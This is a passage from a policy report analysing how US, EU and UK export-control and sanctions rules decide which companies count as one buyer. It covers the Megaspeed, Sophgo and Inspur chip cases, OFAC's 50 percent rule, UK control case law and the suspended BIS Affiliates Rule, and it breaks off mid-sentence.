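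Whether anyone broke the law depends mostly on where the chips are. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, Alibaba could rent them without a licence until November 2026. If any went to China without a licence, that was illegal whoever owned Megaspeed. Malaysia's trade ministry has said that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and chips for use in rented data centres in the country. The ministry also denied having cleared Megaspeed (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). A complete inventory would show where the chips are, but not necessarily who uses them. Officials could learn that only from customer contracts and usage records.

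On the public evidence, Megaspeed looks more like a separate company with a dominant customer than like part of Alibaba. It resembles D, the reseller in the example group, except that it rents chips out and isn't known to serve only one group. A control test would probably leave Megaspeed's purchases out of Alibaba's total. A test that covers companies acting together might include them, depending on how much Alibaba paid in advance and what it could demand in return.

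### The investigation and the Entity List

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, long before the US government blacklisted the company. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of any direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Records of direct sales alone would have left out servers that Megaspeed bought from Aivres. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police have been investigating possible breaches of local law since at least December 2025, as Cherney reported for Reuters.

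BIS announced on 23 November 2026 that it was adding seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, Swiftdata, four other Megaspeed companies and Apex. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but didn't state that any diversion had occurred. Listing the companies together doesn't make them one buyer, because each needs a licence under its own name. BIS's notice doesn't mention that Alibaba owns Apex, and Alibaba itself is not listed.

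Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would block AI chips. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to extend a listing to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS rejected this reading, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A Commerce Department official argued that other regulations already cover advanced chips made abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's analysis of the November rule, BIS kept a provision that applies US controls to foreign-made advanced chips wherever they are going, which supports the official's argument.

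Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had become public by early December. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

Huang's testimony suggests that even a vendor that deals directly with a buyer may not know which companies belong to the buyer's group. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before he testified, but he told Senator Katie Britt that it was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about only through recent reporting. A "no sell" list that covers only the names the vendor knows would miss such affiliates, just as a limit per buyer would. Huang also described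 a new system for checking where chips are, but conceded that some customers and countries might refuse it.

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

Share registers would not have helped in the third case, which involved Sophgo. News emerged in October 2024 that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US controls. The chip matched one that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*.

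Sophgo's known business tie was to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin mining equipment, according to Verdict. Sophgo said that it had obeyed the law and never had any business relationship with Huawei. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, suggested that Sophgo might have sold surplus chips on the grey market, and that Huawei could have got them there. But a processor like the 910B needs a chip designed to work with the memory and other parts around it, so another company's surplus would be unlikely to fit. The match makes it more likely that somebody ordered the chip with Huawei's processor in mind, though it doesn't show who at Sophgo knew.

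CSIS, citing government officials, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a processor. The following month, Lennart Heim gave Reuters an estimate of nearly three million. A 910B performs roughly 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 5,120. Two to three million of them would have 10 to 15 billion TPP, as much as 650,000 to 970,000 H200s. The real amount is probably lower, because some dies fail during assembly and the dies Huawei had in stock weren't computing anything. Even so, the upper end is close to the million H200s that US officials later considered for the whole of China.

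In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Sophgo and linked companies to the Entity List in a rule with 16 new entries, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The Edge Malaysia reported that the Commerce Department listed a total of 25 companies based in China and two in Singapore that day. TSMC has not been listed. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have announced a penalty.

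### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS issued a second rule on the same day to make chip manufacturers check their customers more thoroughly (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). Foundries such as TSMC make chips that other companies design. Before the rule, they relied heavily on the designer's account of what a chip could do and who would use it.

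Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with roughly the 16-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a restricted data centre chip. It then needs a licence to send the chip to any place where such chips require one. There are three main ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved by name, or it belongs to a category of authorised designers. At first this category covered companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries that had no parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
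- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside those places, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The estimate for each die is

transistors = transistor density × area,

and the foundry or packaging company adds up the dies in the finished package. Suppose a designer orders two dies of 250 square millimetres each, on a process with 90 million transistors per square millimetre. Each die has about 22.5 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but a package containing both has 45 billion. BIS is therefore aggregating dies by whether they will work together, much as it does with linked data centres.

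Under this rule, TSMC would have had to treat Sophgo's order as restricted, because Sophgo was a Chinese designer without BIS approval, unless the finished product had few enough transistors and a trusted company packaged it. TSMC wouldn't have had to discover that the chips were going to Huawei. Applying the rule is much easier than proving a hidden relationship between two customers. But small designers with no connection to Huawei face the same presumption and may have to change their packaging company to get their chips made.

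BIS tightened the rule in November 2026, leaving fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips require a licence. It said the change would give it oversight of companies that seek to use advanced production in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining options for designers without approved or authorised status depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The change may therefore affect designers in the five countries newly subject to the licence requirement, as well as Chinese designers.

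If D, the Singapore reseller in the example group, ordered a chip from TSMC that C had designed, TSMC would find no Chinese parent above D. Under the November changes, D's location in Singapore could still limit its options. But the rule does not add D's chips to C's total. It controls what a foundry may make and ship, and a designer that qualifies can order any quantity.

### Which test would have caught each link

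The table applies the tests to the company that might have exceeded a limit or avoided a restriction in each case.

| Test | Inspur and Aivres | Alibaba and Megaspeed | Huawei and Sophgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | No | No | No |
| 50 percent ownership | In 2023, but not at a stake of 33 percent | No known shareholding | No known shareholding |
| 25 percent ownership | Yes, if the reported stake is right | No known shareholding | No known shareholding |
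| Control | Possibly | Probably not | No evidence of it |
| Acting together | Probably | Possibly | Yes, if Sophgo ordered the chips for Huawei |
| Who ends up using the chips | Counts them for customers such as ByteDance | Yes, for the chips that Alibaba rented | Yes, once the chips were traced |

The headquarters test again has no row, because it doesn't join companies.

A lower ownership threshold would be the simplest remedy in Inspur's case, but it would also group companies linked only by investment, such as Alibaba and the AI laboratory Moonshot. A control test would avoid that error if BIS could obtain Aivres's contracts. Counting by use would assign much of Aivres's $3 billion of Blackwell servers to ByteDance and Alibaba, and little to Inspur. That result is right for a limit on each AI developer's computing power, but not for a restriction meant to keep Inspur itself from doing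 business in American technology.

For Megaspeed, counting by use works better than trying to settle its nationality. The rental contracts should show how much capacity Alibaba could use, even if the ownership of Swiftdata remains in dispute. An acting-together test would count all of Megaspeed's purchases as Alibaba's, including chips Megaspeed rented to others. BIS would need evidence that Alibaba had directed or financed the purchase of those chips too.

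Only a rule that groups companies acting together, or one that counts chips by where they end up, could have linked Sophgo's purchases to Huawei. Either rule would have needed some evidence of the connection at the time of sale. The public evidence came from taking apart a finished processor, and by then TSMC had probably made more than two million of the dies.

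## Ownership and control tests in US, EU and UK sanctions

Sanctions authorities have long had to decide when a restriction on one person should also cover a company. Freezing a businessman's assets achieves little if he can keep doing business through a company he owns or controls. The United States relies mainly on a fixed percentage of ownership. The European Union and the United Kingdom also look at ownership but add a control test.

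The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the country's main list of sanctioned persons, a term that includes companies. Americans must block (freeze) the property of anyone on the list and generally may not do business with them. OFAC's British counterpart is the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the finance ministry.

### The US Treasury's 50 percent rule

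OFAC set out its ownership rule in February 2008. According to *OFAC issues revised guidance aggregation ownership interests*, a note by the law firm White & Case, OFAC presumed that a blocked person had an interest in any company in which it held 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Such a company was blocked automatically, even if it was not on a sanctions list. But OFAC informally advised that the stakes of different blocked persons did not have to be added together, so a company would not be blocked under this rule if two blocked persons each held 49 percent of it.

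OFAC ended this in August 2014 with its *Publication of Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014). A company is now blocked if one or more blocked persons own at least 50 percent of it "in the aggregate". The owners don't have to be partners or even know each other. Suppose X and Y are both blocked and each owns 25 percent of a shipping firm:

25 + 25 = 50 percent,

so the firm is blocked. If Y sells a single percentage point to an outsider, the total falls to 49 and the rule no longer covers the firm.

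Control does not count under OFAC's 50 percent rule. But in 2014 OFAC warned Americans to be careful with companies that a blocked person controls while owning less than half, because it may sanction them later. A few of its programmes, including the one for Cuba, already covered more companies, based on ownership or control. BIS adopted its own 50 percent rule for the Entity List in September 2025.

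### Ownership through a chain

OFAC works down a chain of companies one link at a time. For each company, it adds up the stakes held by blocked persons, including companies that the rule has already blocked higher in the chain. If the total is at least 50 percent, the company is blocked too. If the total is lower, the company's own holdings don't count as blocked stakes further down the chain. As Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC issues new guidance on entities owned by blocked persons* explains, OFAC doesn't attribute those holdings to the company's blocked shareholders in proportion to their stakes.

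Suppose a blocked person, X, owns 50 percent of a holding company, K, and K owns 49 percent of a mining company, L. K is blocked, but L isn't, because its only blocked shareholder has 49 percent. If X then buys 1 percent of L directly, blocked shareholders own 50 percent of L in total, and L is blocked as well. K's 49 percent counts in full, although X owns only half of K.

Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives X's economic share of L, which can point the other way:

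| X's stake in K | K's stake in L | X's economic share of L | Is K blocked? | Is L blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 49 percent | 24.5 percent | Yes | No |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent | Yes | Yes |
| 49 percent | 100 percent | 49 percent | No | No |

X's share of L is almost twice as large in the last row as in the middle row, yet only the middle row leads to blocking. OFAC in effect treats a shareholder with 50 percent as owning everything and one with 49 percent as owning nothing. This makes some sense as a rough guide to power, since a shareholder with half the votes can usually at least stop decisions. But a difference of one percentage point at any link in the chain can change the status of every company below it.

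### The EU and UK tests

The EU's ownership threshold is also 50 percent or more, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions tracker new call for evidence on UK ownership and control test*. Guidance from the Council of the EU also lists signs of control, including the power to appoint most of the directors, a contract that gives someone a dominant influence over the company, and the right to use its assets. Another sign is running several businesses as one and publishing consolidated accounts for them. This test is close to the accounting standard that would join Alibaba to its variable interest entities. Any one sign establishes control unless the evidence in the case shows otherwise.

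The UK has two alternative conditions. A sanctioned person meets the first by holding more than 50 percent of a company's shares or votes, or by having the right to appoint or remove most of its directors. The second is met if it is reasonable to expect that the person could, "if P chose to", get the company's affairs conducted as they wish, in most cases or in significant respects. The means don't matter. (In the regulation, P is the person and C the company, which happens to match P and C in the example group.)

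The wording of the second condition comes from a 2003 change to British broadcasting law. The government had found that an earlier definition, based on shares and votes, made it too easy to arrange a company so that nobody formally controlled it.

The three systems also differ on whether to combine the stakes of several sanctioned owners. *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026), which OFAC and OFSI published jointly in June, confirms that OFAC adds up the stakes of all blocked persons and that OFSI generally doesn't. OFSI's *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs* give two exceptions, which apply when the sanctioned shareholders have a joint arrangement or when one shareholder controls another's rights. The EU also adds stakes together, as Crowell & Moring's *UK Government Seeks Evidence on Ownership and Control in Financial Sanctions* implies when it describes possible British alignment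 with the EU and the United States.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | 50 percent or more | 50 percent or more | More than 50 percent |
| Does control alone count? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are separate owners' stakes added? | Yes | Yes | Only if they act jointly or one controls the other's rights |
| X and Y own 25 percent each | Covered | Covered | Not covered without evidence of control |
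| X owns 50 percent of K, which owns 49 percent of L | K only | K only, unless X controls L | Neither, unless X controls them |

OFSI's *UK financial sanctions general guidance* treats each party to a joint arrangement as owning all the shares the arrangement covers. If X and Y each held 30 percent of a company and agreed to vote together, both would count as holding 60 percent. The British exception is therefore close to a test of whether shareholders act together, whereas OFAC adds up stakes even when the shareholders are rivals.

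### Political office: Mints and Litasco

English courts had trouble applying the broad British wording when they had to decide whether President Putin controls Russian companies. In Mints v National Bank Trust, two Russian banks were suing Boris Mints and others for about $850 million, alleging a conspiracy to replace loans with bonds worth little or nothing. Only one of the banks was under UK sanctions. Russia's central bank owned 99 percent of the other, National Bank Trust. Putin and Elena Nabiullina, the central bank's governor, were both under sanctions, and the defendants argued that one or the other controlled National Bank Trust through their official position.

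The first judge held that political power of this kind didn't amount to control, but three appeal judges disagreed in October 2023. They found the regulation clear and wide enough to cover influence that comes from political office, according to the Court of Appeal's official press summary, *Boris Mints and Others v PJSC National Bank Trust and Another* (2023). But the court had already decided that the banks could continue their case even if both were under sanctions, so its view on control wasn't needed for the result and doesn't bind later courts.

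The first judge had worried that the wide reading might put every company in Russia under Putin's control, and so under UK sanctions. The Court of Appeal accepted that this "may well be" the consequence, and said that if so, the government and Parliament should change the wording.

The High Court took a narrower view five weeks later in *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor* (2023). Litasco, a Swiss oil trader owned by the Russian company Lukoil, sued a Senegalese buyer that had not paid most of the price of a cargo of Nigerian oil. The buyer argued that it couldn't lawfully pay because Putin controlled Litasco.

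The judge, Mr Justice Foxton, was prepared to assume that Putin could take over Litasco if he decided to, but didn't think this was enough to establish control. In his view, the regulation concerns influence that a person already has over the company, not influence they could acquire. Otherwise Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of. The influence also had to extend to the relevant part of the company's affairs. Because the sanctions prohibited making funds available to Putin, the buyer needed evidence that Putin could decide how Litasco used the money, and it had none.

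He distinguished Mints on its facts. National Bank Trust belonged to a state body, and the parties had accepted that Putin controlled it, whereas Lukoil is not state-owned. This distinction reasonably reconciles the two judgments, though the regulation's words "if P chose to" give some support to the wider reading.

### Rulings and guidance since 2023

The Foreign Office issued an alert on 16 October 2023, ten days after the appeal judgment, according to the legal commentary site LexBlog. It then gave fuller guidance in the UK government's *Ownership and Control*. The government does not presume that a sanctioned official controls a private company just because the company is based in the official's country, and it says that Putin's presidency doesn't give him control of the whole Russian economy. It also doesn't generally consider that ministers control the public bodies they lead. Evidence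 in a given case can still show control, for example if payments to a public body mostly benefit the official personally.

The guidance gave banks a practical answer, but it did not change the regulation, which the Court of Appeal had suggested amending. OFSI says it can't give definitive guidance on how a court might interpret the law.

In Hellard, a 2024 case, the High Court separated four kinds of control: existing legal control, existing control in practice, potential legal control and potential control in practice. In its *Call for evidence*, which opened in February 2026, the government asked whether these categories help companies apply the "hypothetical" part of the test, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes call for evidence on the ownership and control test* (2026). Under its contract to run C, P would already have control in practice, so C does not fall into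 the hardest of these categories.

Two rulings on the same day in July 2025 show how much a finding of control depends on the facts. Reed Smith's *Tonzip Maritime Ltd v. 2Rivers Pte Ltd (formerly Coral Energy Pte Ltd)* reports that opaque ownership alone doesn't prove control. In the other case, banks had refused to pay more than €280 million under bonds to a company in the EuroChem fertiliser group. The court applied EU sanctions law and found that the Russian businessman Andrey Melnichenko both owned and controlled the company, according to Serle Court's *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 and anr v Société Générale S.A. and ors*. It did so even though a Bermudian trust nominally held the group and Melnichenko had purported to give up his position in the trust, according to McDermott (2025), a law firm that represented another party in the case.

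OFSI received 42 responses to its call for evidence. OFSI's *Ownership and control*, published in June 2026, reports that companies most often had to assess hypothetical control in Russian cases and cases involving state-linked companies, politically connected people or trusts. Their costs rose when they had little information and had to hire lawyers or delay decisions. Respondents disagreed about the remedy, and the government is still reviewing the test. The government is separately considering whether to add sanctioned owners' stakes together and change the threshold, according to OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026).

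### Certainty against reach

The main advantage of a fixed percentage is that a bank and a regulator with the same share register will reach the same answer. This matters especially because OFAC and OFSI can both fine companies that didn't know they were dealing with a sanctioned party, and it is fair for those companies to expect a rule they can check.

The disadvantage is that the owner can check it too, so someone who expects to be sanctioned can sell down to 49 percent and keep control through a loan, a voting agreement or a loyal relative. The Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his four minor children. OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest and stopped the foundations' money from moving through US banks, according to its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026).

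In that guidance, OFAC warns that a transfer on paper doesn't end a blocked person's interest in property. It lists warning signs, none of which is decisive alone, including a price well below market value, a sale to a family member, or a sale shortly before or after the owner is sanctioned.

OFAC had already penalised companies that relied too heavily on the ownership percentage. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian businessman. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company wasn't blocked because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC rejected this because GVA's managers had dealt personally with Kerimov and his nephew and knew that Kerimov still had an interest in the shares. IPI Partners, a Chicago firm, paid about $11.5 million in a similar case, although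 it too had taken legal advice and had received written assurances from the investor.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much of the 50 percent rule remains. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", while Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance sham transactions erodes fifty percent rule ownership* argues that the 2026 guidance erodes the bright line between ownership and control. Davis Polk is right that the percentage no longer gives much protection to a company that knows who really makes the decisions. But the guidance mainly concerns property that a blocked person once held, and it doesn't change how ownership is calculated. A bank that finds that a blocked person holds a 40 percent stake in a company, with no suspicious history, can still generally treat the company as unblocked.

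The control test has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Mints shows that experienced judges can read the same sentence differently, and the difference could affect every company in Russia. Much of the difficulty comes from asking what someone could do, which is harder to establish than what they already do.

Checking who controls a buyer is easier under a limit on chip purchases than under financial sanctions. Banks have to screen huge numbers of payments, often within hours, and can't demand contracts from companies that aren't their customers. BIS has only a small number of licensed Chinese buyers to check and can make disclosure a condition of the licence. A control test therefore seems practical for large chip orders, with an ownership percentage as the starting point.

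### Taint and totals

Sanctions law can't supply the whole rule, however, because OFAC decides only whether a company's owners make it subject to sanctions. An official applying a quota has to decide which buyer's total the company's chips count toward.

Suppose two rival Chinese groups each own 25 percent of an AI laboratory that buys 10,000 H200s. If both groups were under US sanctions, OFAC would add their stakes together and the laboratory would be blocked, without anyone having to decide which group was responsible for it. A quota, however, has to assign the chips to a buyer. Adding them to both groups' totals would count each chip twice, while treating the groups and the laboratory as one buyer would make the rivals share a single allowance. OFAC's way of combining stakes is therefore a poor model for a quota unless the shareholders act together.

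The difference between the US threshold of "50 percent or more" and the UK threshold of "more than 50 percent" matters when two groups each own exactly half of a joint venture. Both groups meet the US threshold, so the venture's chips would count toward both groups' totals. The UK threshold avoids this double counting because only one shareholder can own more than half, but the venture then has no majority owner and gets its own allowance unless someone controls it.

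An official could instead divide chips in proportion to ownership, which OFAC doesn't do. In the example group, P's total would be

30,000 + (0.6 × 20,000) + (0.4 × 40,000) = 58,000.

The other shareholders of B and C would account for the remaining 32,000 chips, so each chip would count only once. But P would stay below a limit of 75,000 even though it could direct the use of 90,000 chips. Proportional counting therefore suits a limit on investment better than one on concentrated computing power.

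Sanctions also pass only from an owner down to the companies it owns. If C alone were under US sanctions, the 50 percent rule wouldn't block its parent P or its sister company A. A quota, by contrast, has to count the parent and sister companies as well.

That raises the question of whether a government can be the parent. The Chinese state owns most of China Mobile and most of China Telecom, two competing groups that both run large cloud businesses. A majority ownership test with no exception for the state would count them as one buyer. A control test based on the widest reading of Mints could count every company in China as one buyer, because the country's leaders could direct any of them if they chose. Foxton's narrower reading would avoid that result for private companies, but a quota would still need a rule for state-owned ones.

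### C under the US and UK tests

If P were under sanctions, the US rule would not block C, the Shenzhen laboratory, because P's 40 percent stake is below 50 percent and its management contract doesn't count as ownership. The rule would block C if the remaining shareholders were also under sanctions, but nothing suggests that they are.

The US result would change if A, the cloud company that P wholly owns, bought 10 percent of C. A would also be blocked, so its stake would be added to P's, for a total of exactly 50 percent. That total would still fall short of the UK's ownership threshold, so the UK result would depend on control.

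P almost certainly meets the British control test already. OFSI's examples of control include a right to exercise a dominant influence under an agreement with the company, if the governing law permits such an agreement. P is using its influence now, which also satisfies Foxton's reading. The other shareholders hold 60 percent and might be able to end the contract, but until they do, P runs the company. P should also meet the EU test, which lists such a contract as a sign of control.

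If regulators used these tests to group buyers for a chip limit, the US percentage test would therefore keep C separate from A and B, while the British test would count all three as one buyer and put them over the limit of 75,000.

The terms of the contract could still change the British result. Foxton's approach suggests asking who controls the affairs that matter for the rule, which here are buying chips and deciding what to run on them. A contract that let P manage only C's offices and payroll would be weak evidence of control. P might also relabel the contract as consultancy and leave C's directors to sign the orders. An official would then need C's board minutes and its correspondence with P to find out who really decided to buy 40,000 H200s.

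## The BIS Affiliates Rule: extending the Entity List to subsidiaries

BIS copied the Treasury's 50 percent rule in September 2025 and applied it to the Entity List. Under this Affiliates Rule, the restrictions on a listed company extend to any foreign company that is at least half owned by it. The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

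### Listed parents and unlisted subsidiaries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) describes the "legally distinct" standard that BIS previously used. A listing covered the named company and its branches in the same country, which are legally part of the company whatever name they use. It didn't cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS also listed that subsidiary. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was usually outside the listing too, unless there was information that the goods were going on to the company in China.

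A listed company could therefore register a new subsidiary and keep buying. Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, said his side of the agency was frustrated by how easy this was, according to the compliance-data company Kharon (2025). BIS could respond only by listing subsidiaries one at a time, which took two years in Inspur's case.

Members of Congress had been complaining about this for some time. In December 2023 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a critical review of BIS, introduced on the committee's page *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* quotes the review's objection that listing one subsidiary at a time "ignores the reality" of how Chinese corporate groups work. The review recommended that BIS at least find a way to extend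 listings automatically to related Chinese companies, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*.

In July 2024, a Senate committee asked for a review of listed companies' parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Seeks Scrutiny of Export Control Evasion, Possible Entity List Additions* (2024) reports that the committee was worried about "a web of subsidiary and shell companies". A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required BIS to adopt a 50 percent rule. Landon Heid, the president's nominee to run export licensing, had already told the Senate that such a rule would be a "simple fix".

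### How the rule works

The rule applies to any foreign company if listed companies own 50 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies. It covers owners on the Entity List, owners on BIS's list of military end users, and some owners under Treasury sanctions. It does not apply to companies in the United States. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that it also leaves out companies whose owners appear only on certain other US lists, such as the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The rule would extend a listing to a company's branches and subsidiaries in every foreign country, so the sales office in Malaysia would come under the restrictions.

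BIS adds together the stakes of all listed owners and works down a chain of companies one link at a time, as the Treasury does. In one BIS example, listed company X owns 35 percent of unlisted company K and listed company Y owns 15 percent. Their stakes total 50 percent, so the rule covers K.

X and Y may face different restrictions. In the example, X needs a licence for everything covered by the export regulations, and BIS presumes it will deny the application. Y needs a licence only for goods on BIS's list of controlled items, and BIS reviews its applications case by case. K gets X's stricter terms, and would get them even if X held 15 percent and Y held 35. By the same logic, K could get those terms if X held 1 percent and Y held 49. K can use a licence exception only if it is open to both owners. For goods made abroad with US technology, BIS combines the two owners' restrictions, so K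 may need licences for goods that X alone could have bought without one.

The exporter has to find out who owns the buyer. If it knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but can't establish how much, it must apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. The application has to name the listed owner and explain how the exporter tried to work out the percentage. If BIS then finds that listed companies own less than half, it returns the application and tells the exporter that the sale doesn't require a licence.

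An exporter can break the rule without knowing that a listed company is involved, because liability is strict. The exporter's knowledge affects only the penalty. This standard is harsher than the one in the November 2026 rule on remote access, under which a vendor needs a licence only if it has knowledge of the data centre's Chinese customers.

Below 50 percent, ownership is a warning sign. If a listed company has a significant minority stake in the buyer, or other significant ties to it such as shared directors, BIS tells exporters to investigate further. They have to satisfy themselves that the goods won't end up with the listed company. BIS advises the same caution when the buyer is the parent of a listed company, a case the rule doesn't otherwise cover. Signs of control are therefore only a reason to check, whereas under the British sanctions test control alone is enough to extend sanctions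 to a company.

BIS can list a company by name even when listed owners hold less than half of it, and a company covered by the 50 percent rule can ask for an exclusion. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury, makes both decisions. It adds companies to the list by majority vote, but an exclusion requires a unanimous vote because it changes the listed owner's entry, so any one department can block it.

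### Six weeks in force

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, the day before it was published. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said in a press release that most restrictions would begin 60 days after publication. The difference may be due to a temporary licence in the rule, which let exporters keep selling to affiliates in allied and partner countries until 28 November. The licence also covered affiliates in most other countries if they were joint ventures with unlisted companies from the United States or those countries. BIS suspended the rule before the licence expired, so many of these affiliates never faced the new restrictions.

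The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) reports that the Treasury Secretary first announced the suspension in a television interview on 30 October, after Presidents Trump and Xi had met in South Korea. A White House fact sheet followed on 1 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) formally suspended the rule for one year from 10 November. In exchange, China agreed to suspend the rare-earth controls it had announced in October, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

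Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that the suspension applies to the affiliates of all listed companies, including those outside China. So a listed Russian company's subsidiary in a third country benefited from a deal that Russia wasn't part of.

The restrictions return automatically if BIS does nothing, as Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned companies in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. They advised companies to use the year to fill gaps in what they knew about their customers' owners. Days before the year was up, BIS extended the suspension by two months. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) keeps the rule on hold "through" 10 January 2027 in one place and "until" that date in another, so it is unclear whether the rule would return on the 10th or the 11th.

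BIS didn't use the extension to revise the rule. The Federal Register (2025) records 29 public comments, which BIS has left for later rulemaking. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their governments' disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026). BIS doesn't appear to have announced any decision between then and early December.

In the meantime, BIS is again naming subsidiaries individually. When it listed Megaspeed four days after the Shenzhen meeting, it also had to name Megaspeed's owner and four other companies in the group. Some of Megaspeed's seven subsidiaries may still be unlisted. If the Affiliates Rule returns, it will cover every foreign subsidiary at least half-owned by Megaspeed. It won't cover Alibaba, because Alibaba is the parent of a listed company, Apex, and not a subsidiary of one.

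### China's 50 percent rule for rare earths

China's October controls also included an ownership test. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China's commerce ministry issued Announcement No. 61. The ministry said it would in principle refuse licences for rare-earth exports to foreign companies on its control list or watch list, and to subsidiaries and branches in which those companies held 50 percent or more. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic products, and China dominates their refining.

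The two rules differ in how they treat shared ownership. Under the Chinese wording, each listed company's stake appears to count separately. If two listed American companies each owned 30 percent of a joint venture, neither would own half of it, so the Chinese rule would seem not to apply. BIS would add the two stakes in a similar Chinese venture and treat it as 60 percent owned by listed companies.

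The Chinese rule also covered fewer goods. It applied to rare-earth items, while an Entity List restriction can apply to everything under the US export regulations. But both governments claimed authority over some goods made abroad. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) explains that some of the Chinese measures applied to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths or made with Chinese technology.

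China has suspended Announcement No. 61 and five related notices for the same period as the Affiliates Rule. It announced a two-month extension on 9 November 2026, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports, and the suspension now also ends on 10 January 2027. If the two governments don't reach another agreement by then, both ownership rules could return within a day or so of each other. Other Chinese mineral and technology controls remain in force.

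### How many companies, and at what cost

All the published estimates of the rule's coverage are large, but they measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Kharon, September 2025 | "Many thousands" of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions | Subsidiaries worldwide, some of them in the United States |
| WireScreen, October 2025 | More than 20,000 | Chinese companies, including some that have closed |
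| Sayari, October 2025 | "Tens of thousands" | Unlisted companies worldwide |

Kharon made its estimate before BIS published the rule, and the final rule excludes the American subsidiaries. WireScreen (2025) gives the most specific figure, 20,000, which is more than fifteen times the roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. That comparison overstates the practical effect, because the 20,000 includes closed companies, which can't buy chips. It also includes affiliates of companies on other lists, while the 1,300 doesn't include those companies. WireScreen's finding that only about a third of listed companies have an active subsidiary above the 50 percent line is probably more useful to an exporter.

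WireScreen, Kharon and Sayari, which published its estimate in the *BIS50 Report* (2025), all sell data on company ownership, so they gain if exporters think tracing ownership is too big a job to do alone. But individual cases suggest that the gap was real. In September 2025, BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, an engineering software company, and one of its subsidiaries for developing software for military customers. Kharon then found several unlisted companies further down the group that had also done business with military customers, including the Chinese army.

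BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 more licence applications and 35 more requests for exclusion a year. It puts the paperwork at 29.4 minutes for an application and 15 hours for a request. That comes to

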